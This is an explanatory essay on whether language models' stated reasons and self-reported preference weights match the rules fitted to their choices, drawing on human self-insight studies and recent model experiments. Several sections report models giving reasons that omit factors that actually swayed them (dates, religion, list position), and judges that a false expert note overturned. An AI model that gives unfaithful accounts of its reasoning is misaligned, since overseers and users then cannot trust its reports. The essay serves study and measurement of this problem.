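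Layout can matter too. Behavioural economists and marketers use language models to simulate customers, and Behnam Mohammadi warned in 2024 that adding newline characters to such a prompt could change a model's choice. The November 2026 revision of his 2024 paper, *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, shows that newer open-weight models still have this problem. He asked four of them to choose between a five-hour flight for $200 and a two-hour flight for $350, and read the probabilities of the answers directly, so random sampling did not affect the results. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.92 to 0.59. For Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, four invisible characters raised that probability from 0.44 to 0.53, and a fifth lowered it to 0.50.

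These changes could be simple shifts, but wording also altered the effect of price. Raising the cheaper flight's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 with the original wording and by 2.50 after ten minor edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at". Mohammadi also inserted "only" before "$200" in all 1,024 prompts that combinations of the ten edits can produce. This addition raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 prompts, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

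The flight example is a close call, and the models had to answer without reasoning (or, for Muse Glimmer, with very little), so these results may exaggerate the problem for easier choices or for models that reason first. When one flight was better in one respect and at least as good in the other, all four models chose it with probability above 0.9.

### When an average over prompts means something

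Researchers often deal with these effects by averaging over several orders and wordings. This works well if the changes only shift the choices, because the weights are then the same in every version. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev compared statements from political science studies in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in just under 9% of pairs, but the scores estimated from the two orders correlated at 0.98, so averaging them loses almost nothing.

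If the weights differ between versions, the average depends on the mix of versions, just as an AMCE depends on the mix of options. Muse Glimmer's response to price was −3.25 with one wording and −2.50 with the other. The midpoint is within 15% of both, so it is a usable summary of those two wordings. The average is misleading for the word "only", which changed the probability in three quarters of the prompts but had an average effect of −0.01.

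Researchers can tell these cases apart by fitting the weights separately for each order and wording, then checking whether they differ by more than sampling error. They should also compare the ratios of the weights, in case only the model's consistency has changed. A stricter check is to leave out one wording and test whether weights fitted to the others predict the choices made with it. Pooling all the wordings before splitting the data would not show whether the weights carry over to a new wording, since every wording would appear in both the fitted and the held-out choices.

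Whether to average also depends on the information in the context. A blank line contains no information about the user, so an average over layouts is a reasonable forecast for someone who doesn't know which layout the model will receive. A company that sends the same template every time should estimate the weights with that template. Averaging a shopper who wants a treat with one who needs a replacement gives weights that may suit neither, so the regression should include the shopper's stated purpose as a factor that can interact with price and quality.

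## Asking a model for weights when the true rule is known

Estimating weights separately for every wording and every mix of options can take thousands of queries, but asking a model how heavily it weighs each factor takes only one. The model's answer may be wrong, though. A researcher can compare it with weights estimated from the model's choices, but those estimates have errors of their own. Some researchers therefore teach a model a rule with known weights and then ask it what the weights are. Psychologists did the same with people in the 1970s, during a dispute about how well people know the reasons for their own decisions.

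### Early tests of self-insight

Studies of *self-insight* compare the weights a person reports with weights estimated from that person's judgments, as Hoffman did with his two judges. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. John and Edwards (1978) wrote in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* that the literature of that time suggested people usually reported their weights poorly.

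Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the process behind a judgment. When asked for a reason, people name a cause that seems plausible, and sometimes they happen to be right.

In one experiment, women read the file of a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. Five factors varied between readers: whether the file mentioned her good looks, her excellent academic record, a serious car accident or a spilled cup of coffee, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers, who had not read a file, guessed the effects. The table gives the correlations.

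| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the observers were just as accurate about it (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of insight only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

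This standard is sensible, but the experiment was a hard test for the readers. Each read only one file, so she couldn't compare her rating with the one she would have given without the spilled coffee. The researchers also couldn't estimate any individual reader's weights, so the correlations compare group averages across only five factors.

John and Edwards came to the opposite conclusion after teaching people a rule. Nine students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds from four ratings between 0 and 10. After each estimate, a computer showed them the "true" price:

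price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500 + random error

The students then gave the least important factor 10 points and scored the others relative to it. Prices calculated from these reported weights had a median correlation of 0.94 with prices calculated from the true weights, compared with 0.76 for equal weights.

However, quite different weights can produce closely correlated prices. The correct answer was 80 points for carat, 40 for cut, 20 for clarity and 10 for colour. If a student had answered 40, 30, 20 and 10, the ratio of carat to colour would have been half the true one, but the resulting prices would still have had a correlation of 0.97 with the true prices, assuming uncorrelated ratings. Three of the nine students ranked cut first, although their own price estimates had followed the true rule closely. All the students had also seen the true prices,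 so their answers could have come from what they had learned about diamonds rather than from any knowledge of their own judgments.

Another approach, used by Reilly and Doherty (1992) in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, is to ask people to recognise their weights instead of stating them. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had estimated from their prescriptions. A doctor who fails this test may just be bad at recognising a list of weights. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes every such study as recovering two models of the judge, one by statistics and one from the judge's own description.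 A mismatch between them can come from an error in either.

### Homes, films and schools

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a much larger test. In each of three experiments, about 240 Americans made 100 choices between two homes or two films, which differed on nine factors. Afterwards they reported how much they had cared about each factor and which direction they preferred. Within each person, the correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments on homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who read a description of the experiments on homes predicted 0.44 on average.

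The study also applied a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's standard. New participants saw all of one earlier participant's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. Their correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the earlier participants knew something that observers didn't learn from the choices alone.

Besides graded weights, these experiments tested whether people decided on a single factor, weighed all the factors they used equally, or counted only which option was better on each factor, ignoring by how much. Graded weights gave the best fit for only 40% of participants. In the experiments on homes, about half relied on a single factor, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. People were less accurate about their method than about their weights.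 Between 35% and 47% identified the best-fitting method, compared with 17% by chance. However, all the methods were sums over the factors, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their models left out interactions.

The format may have encouraged simple rules. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) suspect that making many choices in a row pushes people towards lexicographic strategies. Their own test uses only 14 choices.

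Self-insight also looks worse on a different measure. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the parents' reported weights would have led to a different choice in 16% of cases. For each of seven factors, the researchers checked whether parents who rated it as more important also gave it more weight in their choices. The average correlation was 0.39. Knowing that most people care more about one factor than another can be enough to do well on the measure used for homes, but it doesn't help on this one, which compares parents with each other on the same factor.

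### Planting a rule in a language model

Plunkett and colleagues tested self-reports in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, two language models that have since been superseded. They taught the models new preferences by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples of the answers a model should give.

They invented 100 agents, each with its own kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Every choice involved five factors, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each factor. A negative weight meant the agent preferred less of that factor. The agent always took the option with the higher weighted sum. The models trained on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in total, and were never given the weights.

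The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for every agent and estimated its weights from those choices with a logistic regression. In separate conversations, they asked it to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily it had weighted each factor, from −100 to 100. They asked ten times per agent and averaged the answers. Because the model couldn't see its earlier choices in these conversations, it couldn't work out its weights by rereading them.

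One agent, Jason Bourne, chose between central vacuum systems. The two systems below come from the paper, but the weights and the ranges used to put the factors on a common scale are invented.

| Factor | System A | System B | (A − B) / range | Planted weight | Estimated weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | −40 | −0.2 | 40 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 0.15 | 70 | 0.8 | 10 |
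| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | −20 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 0.40 | 80 | 2.1 | 70 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | 0.20 | 30 | 1.2 | 45 |

This Bourne likes noise and dislikes suction, so common sense would be a poor guide to his choices. Multiplying each planted weight by the difference between the systems gives

18.8 + 10.5 − 8 + 32 + 6 = 59.3

The total is positive, so Bourne chooses system A, and the training example contains only that answer. A model can learn the ratios between the weights from such examples, but not their overall size.

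After training, the model makes 50 choices of its own, and suppose that the regression finds the estimated weights in the table. The model has learned that hose reach matters most but has kept some ordinary preferences, such as a liking for good filtration. For the pair in the table, its estimated log-odds of choosing A are

0.09 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.84 + 0.24 = 1.41

which is a probability of 80%. The estimated weights have a correlation of 0.86 with the planted ones.

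The last column shows the weights the model reported. The model correctly ranked hose reach first, and its reported weights have a correlation of 0.54 with the estimated weights. But it reported a weight of 40 for suction, although its choices show a slight preference for less suction. Predictions based on the reported weights would usually be wrong when two systems differed only in suction.

### How accurate the reports were

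The correlations from the actual experiment cover all the agents and factors together.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated and planted weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original models and estimated weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the fine-tuned models and estimated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported and estimated weights for untaught preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
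| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The second row shows that a model without the planted preferences could not guess them. That model serves much the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's observers.

For the fourth row, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again, training them to answer the question about weights with the planted weights of 50 agents. They tested the models on the other 50 agents, then swapped the two halves and averaged the results. The last two rows concern 100 new agents whose preferences nobody had taught the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. They estimated the models' weights for these agents from 100 choices per agent. Training on the planted weights made the models' reports about these preferences more accurate too.

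Correlations between weights are hard to interpret, but we can roughly convert them into agreement between choices. Suppose that the factors are uncorrelated and vary equally, and that the differences in score follow a normal distribution. If the scores from two sets of weights have a correlation of r, then the share of pairs in which both sets favour the same option is

1 − arccos(r)/π

The planted weights average about zero, so the correlation between the reported and estimated weights is close to the correlation between the scores they produce. At a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights would pick the same option as the estimated ones in about 68% of pairs. At 0.75, they would do so in about 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reports therefore contain information about the models' choices, but someone who relied on them would still make many wrong predictions.

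The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because 50 choices don't determine five weights precisely and errors in the estimated weights lower the correlation.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models to people and say the highest known correlation for people is about 0.80. Morris and colleagues found 0.86 in one experiment. The human and model figures aren't directly comparable, because the human ones average a separate correlation for each person, and many of those people used only one factor.

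### Better self-knowledge or better use of the scale?

Training on accurate reports may have taught the models how to use the answer scale rather than improved their knowledge of their weights. The models were asked how *heavily* they had weighted each factor on a scale from −100 to 100, with no explanation of what a negative number meant. A model could reasonably have treated this as a question about importance and given every factor a positive number.

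Suppose that a model chooses flats with weights of −2.0 for price, 0.8 for size and −0.4 for noise, and that it reports weights of 90, 40 and 20 when asked. The report gives the relative importance of the factors almost perfectly, but its correlation with the estimated weights is −0.75. If training teaches the model to put a minus sign in front of factors that count against a flat, it will report −90, 40 and −20, and the correlation will be almost 1. The training will have raised the correlation without improving the model's knowledge of its own preferences.

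About half of the planted weights were negative, so the correct reports gave the models many examples of how to use the sign. This could explain part of the improvement on untaught preferences too. Checking the reports' accuracy on direction and size separately, before and after training, would help settle the question.

Common sense is also harder to rule out as an explanation for accurate reports of the untaught preferences. The planted weights were random, so the original models failed to guess them. But a model may choose a cereal for Jean Valjean based on general beliefs about what such a person would want, then use the same beliefs to report the weights. An unrelated model with similar beliefs might describe those choices just as well. To test whether a model's reports draw on information about itself that other models lack, researchers could ask other models to report the same weights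 and compare their accuracy.

### What a planted weighted sum shows about additivity

The researchers chose a weighted sum as the planted rule, so the experiment tests whether a model can report such a rule after learning it. It doesn't show that models use weighted sums when nobody has taught them to.

Even for the planted preferences, the correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 don't show that the models learned the whole sum. If a model in the vacuum example had learned Bourne's weights for noise and hose reach but ignored the other three factors, its weights would still have a correlation of 0.88 with the planted ones. A model could also have learned a rule in which the factors interact but their average effects are close to the planted weights. A comparison with a formula that includes interactions might reveal such a rule.

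For the untaught preferences, the regression assumed the additive form. The question about weights imposed the same form on the reports, since the model had to answer with five numbers and nothing else. If noise affected a model's choices only in expensive flats, the model could not have reported this. If it gave noise a weight that matched the average effect of noise on its choices, the researchers would have counted the report as accurate.

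Morris and colleagues at least let people say that they had used a single factor or equal weights. Adding such a question to the experiment on language models would be easy, and so would asking whether the weight of one factor depended on another. (Reports can also be tested against rules that nobody planted, which raises the problem of establishing what the rule was.)

### Introspection or a learned description

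Plunkett and colleagues call the reports descriptions of internal processes, but say they are "agnostic" about whether the models introspected. Fine-tuning on an agent's choices might have taught a model both to choose in a certain way and to describe the agent as having certain preferences. The model could then answer the question without examining how it makes a choice, much as the students in the diamond experiment could have answered from what they had learned about diamonds.

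Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this the "most carefully controlled positive result in this literature" but agree that it leaves open whether models introspect. They set two requirements for introspection. The first, *privileged access*, is that the report must depend on something inside the model that the prompt doesn't reveal. Random weights and separate conversations largely meet this requirement. The second is that the model must represent something about its own processing, not just produce a correct answer about itself. A model could report accurately from a stored fact, such as "Bourne wants a long hose", without meeting the second requirement.

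They add that privileged access depends on the observer. Someone who sees only the question can't know the weights, but someone who collects many of the model's choices can estimate them, as the researchers did. Morris and colleagues gave their human observers this advantage, and the people who had made the choices still did better. A similar test for language models would show another model 50 of the fine-tuned model's choices and ask it for the weights. If its answers correlated with the estimated weights at more than 0.54, reading the choices would reveal the weights more accurately than asking GPT-4o without the extra training.

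For many practical purposes, the source of an accurate report doesn't matter. For a user who wants to know which vacuum system a model will favour, a stored description is as useful as an introspective one, as long as it stays accurate. But if later training changed the model's choices and not its description of them, the reports would become inaccurate, and the user couldn't tell from the reports alone. Finding out whether choices and reports depend on the same part of the network requires measurements inside the model.

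### Planting rules that are not additive

The same method could test whether models can report other kinds of rules. Researchers could train a model on the choices of some agents who follow a plain weighted sum and others who care about noise only in expensive flats. They would then ask the model the same questions about every agent, including whether price changes how much noise matters. If the model described all the agents as using fixed weights, it would be giving the most familiar kind of answer rather than describing its choices. Accurate answers would show that models can report interactions as well as weights.

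If an agent followed the lexicographic rule for flats and each factor had only three levels, a weighted sum would fit its choices equally well, so a model trained on them would have no evidence of which rule the agent followed. The researchers would need training examples with price differences small enough to separate the two rules. They would also need to confirm that the model's own choices followed the planted rule on new pairs of this kind. Otherwise, a report that didn't match the planted rule could still accurately describe what the model had learned instead.

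## Comparing stated reasons with a model's choices

Plunkett and colleagues could compare a model's reported weights with the weights they had planted in it. An ordinary model has no planted weights, so researchers have to compare its stated reasons with a rule fitted to its choices.

### Naming the main driver

Freedman and Toni compared models' stated reasons with their choices, one choice at a time. They tested four small models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B. Each ran in two settings, one with little or no reasoning and one with more. In the problems about drugs, the model had to choose the drug that would give patients the better outcome after five years. Each drug was better than the other on at least one factor. The model replied in a single line with its choice and the most important factor for that choice, such as "B. Safety."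 Each problem came in four versions, with different labels and orders of factors, and the researchers collected three replies to each version.

In their logistic rule, the *main driver* of a choice is the factor that contributes most to the option the rule predicts. The weights in this example are invented.

| Factor | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
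| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Safety | High | Low | +2 | 1.2 | +2.4 |
| Durability | Low | High | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Adherence | Low | Medium | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | | | +1.8 |

The rule gives drug A a probability of 86%. Safety contributes most to this result, even though efficacy has the largest weight, because the drugs differ by two levels in safety and only one in efficacy. If the model replied "A. Efficacy.", its choice would match the rule but its stated reason would not.

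Although the fitted rules matched 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, the most influential factor in the rule matched the factor the model named in only 61.0% of replies. The models weren't naming factors arbitrarily, since they named an irrelevant factor in at most 0.3% of replies when the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border.

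### How low is 61%?

Some of the mismatches result from how the comparison works. When the rule predicts the wrong option, its main driver is an advantage of the option the model rejected. A model that always names an advantage of the option it chose can't match that driver. Because the rules mispredicted 19.6% of the choices, such a model could have matched at most 80.4% of the drivers. If the models always gave reasons of this kind, the factor they named matched the driver in about 76% of the correctly predicted choices (61.0 divided by 80.4).

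However, a model could also do well by guessing. If the researchers drew the levels evenly, a model that picked at random among the advantages of its chosen option would name the main driver roughly 60% of the time, partly because each option has exactly one advantage in about a quarter of the pairs, which leaves only one sensible factor to name.

The table shows averages over the three topics. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first, so it should be compared with the 60% for guessing.

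| Model | Reasoning | Choices matched | Named factors matched | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Less | 87% | 70% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | More | 86% | 78% | 91% |
| GPT-5-nano | Less | 83% | 48% | 58% |
| GPT-5-nano | More | 80% | 64% | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B | Less | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | More | 82% | 69% | 85% |
| Ministral-3-14B | Less | 77% | 56% | 73% |
| Ministral-3-14B | More | 65% | 44% | 67% |

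The results behind the overall figure of 61% therefore vary widely. With more reasoning, GPT-5-mini usually named the factor that the rule identified, while GPT-5-nano with less reasoning did no better than a random choice among sensible answers. More reasoning helped three of the four models. The exception was Ministral, whose two settings were separately trained versions, so the difference between them may not be due to reasoning.

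Disagreement also depended on how close the top two factors were. For this analysis, Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model actually chose. The model named a different factor 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. We would expect this if many mismatches were near-ties. But the gap between contributions tends to be large when the chosen option has only one advantage, so the lower rate is probably partly due to there being fewer sensible factors to name.

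### Removing the named factor and the fitted one

If the model's stated reason is efficacy but the rule identifies safety, a researcher can remove each factor in turn and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this by either deleting the factor's levels from the prompt or setting both options to medium on that factor. The second method leaves no missing information for the model to fill in.

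In the example above, setting safety to medium for both drugs would lower the log-odds of A from 1.8 to −0.6, so its probability would fall from 86% to 35%. Setting efficacy to medium for both would lower the log-odds only to 0.3, and A would still be the more likely choice at 57%. If the rule is right, making the options equal on the most influential factor should change the choice more often than making them equal on another factor.

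The researchers tested three combinations of model and topic and found 314 cases in which the factor the model named as its reason differed from the driver identified by fitting a weighted sum to its choices.

| Factor taken away | Choice changed after removing its levels | Choice changed after setting both to medium |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted driver | 59% | 60% |
| Named factor | 36% | 31% |

In these cases, the fitted rule predicted what would change the choice better than the model's own answer did. The named factor may have had very little effect. Across all the models, two replies to versions of the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time even with nothing removed. Some of the changes in the table would therefore have happened anyway, and repeating the original prompts in the same 314 cases would show how many.

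The test compares the two factors' effects on the choice, which anyone trying to influence the model needs to know. It doesn't show that the model computed a weighted sum.

### Three rules for the same choices

The main driver depends on the fitted rule, so Freedman and Toni repeated the analysis with two more flexible rules. One was additive but not linear, with separate weights for one-level and two-level differences. The other had a separate probability for every combination of the four differences, so it could in principle represent any interaction between them.

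| Rule | Choices matched | Named factors matched |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.804 | 0.610 |
| Additive but not linear | 0.805 | 0.609 |
| Cell by cell | 0.806 | 0.605 |

The cell-by-cell rule gained only 0.2 percentage points, which supports an additive description of these choices. If the effect of a safety advantage depended strongly on which drug had the efficacy advantage, the rule should have predicted better, given enough data.

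But the test was weak, because the researchers pulled the cell-by-cell rule towards the additive one. For a cell with n replies, k of which chose option A, it predicts

P(A) = (k + λp₀) / (n + λ)

where p₀ is the additive rule's prediction and λ controls the strength of the pull. Suppose all six replies in a cell chose A, the additive rule predicts 0.60, and λ is 20. The cell-by-cell rule then predicts (6 + 12)/26 = 0.69, although the observed share was 1. In a cell with no replies, it predicts exactly what the additive rule does.

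Many cells had little data. There were only 400 training problems for 232 possible combinations of differences, counting a pair and its mirror image as one. If levels were drawn evenly, about one new problem in six would fall in a cell with no training data. With so little data, it is sensible to pull the estimates towards a simpler rule, and the researchers chose λ by testing predictions on held-out data. But pulling the estimates this way means that the two rules would have scored similarly even if moderate interactions existed.

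All three rules also miss effects that depend on the options' absolute levels, because they use only the *differences* between the options. Suppose safety strongly affects a model's choice when both drugs are highly effective but hardly affects it when both are ineffective. Two effective drugs that differ by one level of safety fall in the same cell as two ineffective drugs with the same safety difference. The cell-by-cell rule has to make the same prediction for both pairs, so it can't detect this interaction however much data it has.

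The models' inconsistency is better evidence that the additive rule missed little. Replies to the same problem disagreed so often that a rule with one answer per problem could match at most about 85% of replies. The additive rule already matched 80%, so including interactions between factors could have added at most about five percentage points. Interactions could still have changed which factor mattered most in some cases.

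### A weight mixes beliefs with values

Even a perfectly estimated weight doesn't show why a factor matters. Suppose a model decides whether a patient has heart disease. An abnormal heart trace could have a large weight because the model treats it as strong evidence of disease, or because the model treats missing a case as a very serious error.

Let p be the model's probability that the patient has the disease, and let the model assign costs to a missed diagnosis and a false alarm. With the noise scale set to 1, its log-odds of diagnosing the disease rather than ruling it out are

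(cost of a missed diagnosis) × p − (cost of a false alarm) × (1 − p)

The two imaginary models in the table have different beliefs and different values.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease if the trace is normal | 10% | 20% |
| Probability of disease if the trace is abnormal | 30% | 60% |
| Cost of a missed diagnosis | 5 | 2 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds of diagnosing if the trace is normal | −0.4 | −0.4 |
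| Log-odds of diagnosing if the trace is abnormal | +0.8 | +0.8 |

A regression on the two models' choices would give the abnormal trace a weight of 1.2 for both, even though model 1 treats the trace as weaker evidence and missed diagnoses as more serious than model 2 does. The models would react differently to a new study showing that the trace is unreliable, or to an instruction to avoid false alarms.

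The same ambiguity affects the drug problems. The prompt instructs the model to pursue the best outcome after five years, so a large weight on safety may reflect a prediction that safe drugs produce better outcomes rather than a separate preference for safety.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. They then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions, given those probabilities. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. A model could also defer, which had its own penalty.

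The researchers tested how well a set of costs described a model by calculating the lowest-cost action in each case and checking whether the model had taken it. They tested both the fitted costs and the costs that the models reported when asked about either the condition in general or a particular patient.

| Model | Fitted costs | Reported costs, general | Reported costs, by patient | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's probability |
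|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 24% | 28% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 58% | 58% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 55% | 60% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 41% | 32% | 95% |

The fitted costs described every model's decisions better than the reported costs did, though only slightly for Llama. In the diabetes task, the fitted costs explained 99% of the decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its reported costs explained none. A high percentage doesn't always mean that a model weighed the factors carefully, because in some tasks the models almost always deferred, and a rule with a very low cost for deferring easily predicts that.

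The reported costs are also limited as evidence of self-knowledge. The prompt told the models that they were helping to design a diagnostic system and asked, "What do you think the relative costs should be". A doctor could sincerely say that missing a disease *should* count ten times as much as a false alarm and still act as if it counted three times as much. The decision prompt also did not present deferral as an action with consequences. It asked whether the model could make a decision, and the researchers counted "no" as deferring. A model may have said no because it was unsure, without comparing the cost of more tests with the cost of a mistake.

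The method also depends on the probabilities the models report. Yamin and colleagues added random errors to these probabilities and found that the estimated cost ratios barely changed. A consistent error would be harder to notice. If a model reported a probability of 20% but acted on one of 40%, the analysis would overstate the weight it gave to avoiding missed diagnoses.

Beliefs and values also didn't stay separate when the researchers tried to change one at a time. When they told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but they moved the wrong way in an eighth of the settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in a quarter with minimal reasoning. When the prompts supplied accurate probabilities, which should have changed only the models' beliefs, the models also deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. One possible reason is that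 the sample reply to whether the model could decide was "No" in the basic prompt and "Yes" in the prompts with probabilities.

### Factors the model doesn't mention

The models discussed so far could choose their reason from a short list. When models write reasons freely, they can also leave out a factor that affected the choice. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) had twelve models choose one of five hotels and explain the choice in a sentence or two. Ratings and prices had the largest average effects on the choices. The rank correlation between how often a model's reasons mentioned a factor and how much that factor affected its choices ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the models.

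The agreement is fairly good, but most people would guess that ratings and prices matter most, so a model could achieve much of it with common sense. The errors are more revealing. The models rarely mentioned a hotel's position in the list, although being first was worth about $12 a night. They also seldom mentioned the number of reviews, although having more reviews raised a hotel's chances, and they mentioned brand more often than its tiny effect justified.

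Language models that judge texts show larger gaps. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models, most of them since superseded, to pick the better of two stories or two answers to a question. They added false labels to the texts, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)", then swapped the labels and asked again. The shift in the table is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first text before and after the swap.

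| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Reasons that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Answers | −3 | 46% |

The figures behind the first row come from an earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025). GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it had the recent label, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. None of its reasons mentioned the dates.

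GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points, so candid reasons would have mentioned the date at least sometimes. They wouldn't have to mention the label every time, because in many pairs one text is clearly better and the label makes no difference. In the last row, by contrast, Qwen's reasons often mentioned ethnicity although it hardly affected the verdicts.

A stated reason can also be true even if it leaves out a label. The date may have led the judge to treat the older answer as less accurate, and the judge may then have chosen the other answer for its accuracy. The reason would correctly describe the last step but omit what influenced it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looks for this kind of influence by checking whether a judge's explanation changes with the labels even when its verdict stays the same.

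Newer judges are still easy to sway. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judges tools for checking whether another AI system had completed a task, along with a false note saying that an expert had already judged the result. The note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges, however, the judge stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the note, so a reader could have seen why the verdict changed.

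### When is a factor unmentioned?

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests factors that might matter. The system then writes two versions of each application, with and without the factor, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor if the effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

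The search found that gender, race, religion, English proficiency and formal writing shifted decisions by a few percentage points among seven models that decided on job interviews, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. It cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed.

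The 30% threshold is hard to interpret because some decisions flip by chance. The reported p-value implies that about 350 of the 2,500 loan decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. If the 130 were chance flips, there were probably about 130 chance flips in the other direction too. That leaves about 90 flips caused by religion, or a quarter of the total. A model that cited religion every time it mattered would therefore cite it in about 25% of the flipped pairs, which is below the threshold, so the search would still report the factor as unmentioned. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs, about half that rate, so it probably left religion out in many of the cases where it mattered, but probably not in nearly nine out of ten of them.

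Models also differ in how often they mention a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its replies, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In some of these replies, the model mentioned the factor only to call it irrelevant, but the search still counted the factor as cited. Arcuschin and colleagues add that some unmentioned factors may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

### Why reports and choices can disagree

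**Poor self-knowledge** could explain why a model's stated reasons don't match its choices. Like the people Nisbett and Wilson described, the model may name a reason because it is plausible. GPT-5-nano's results with less reasoning fit this explanation, since the factors it named matched the fitted drivers of its choices about as often as random but sensible reasons would have. So do the results for judges that responded to dates but wrote only about quality.

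**Noisy choices** can produce a mismatch even if every report is accurate, because a model's weights may vary from one reply to the next. In the drug example, safety contributes 2.4 on average and efficacy 1.5, but efficacy might contribute more in some replies. The model could then correctly name efficacy, while the fitted rule would still rank safety first. To reduce the effect of this variation, Freedman and Toni also took the most common answer among the twelve replies to each problem. The rules matched 87% of the most common choices, up from 80% for individual replies, but only 57% of the most commonly named factors. Random variation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the mismatches.

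**A wrong fitted rule** can also cause disagreement with the models' reports. The linear and cell-by-cell rules picked the same main driver in 93% of cases, so switching between them would not remove the disagreement. A rule that included interactions between the levels themselves might pick different drivers. A planted rule is a more reliable standard if the model has learned it. Changing a concept while holding the rest of the input fixed can test a factor's effect without assuming a weighted sum.

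Finally, the model may have **understood the question differently**. "The most important factor" in the drug example could mean efficacy, which has the largest weight, or safety, which contributes most to this choice. In separate conversations, Freedman and Toni also asked the models to score how decisive the difference on each factor was, from 0 to 1. A factor on which the options are tied can't be decisive, but GPT-5-mini with less reasoning gave tied factors a positive score almost nine times out of ten, as if the question were about the factor's general importance. With more reasoning, it almost never did.

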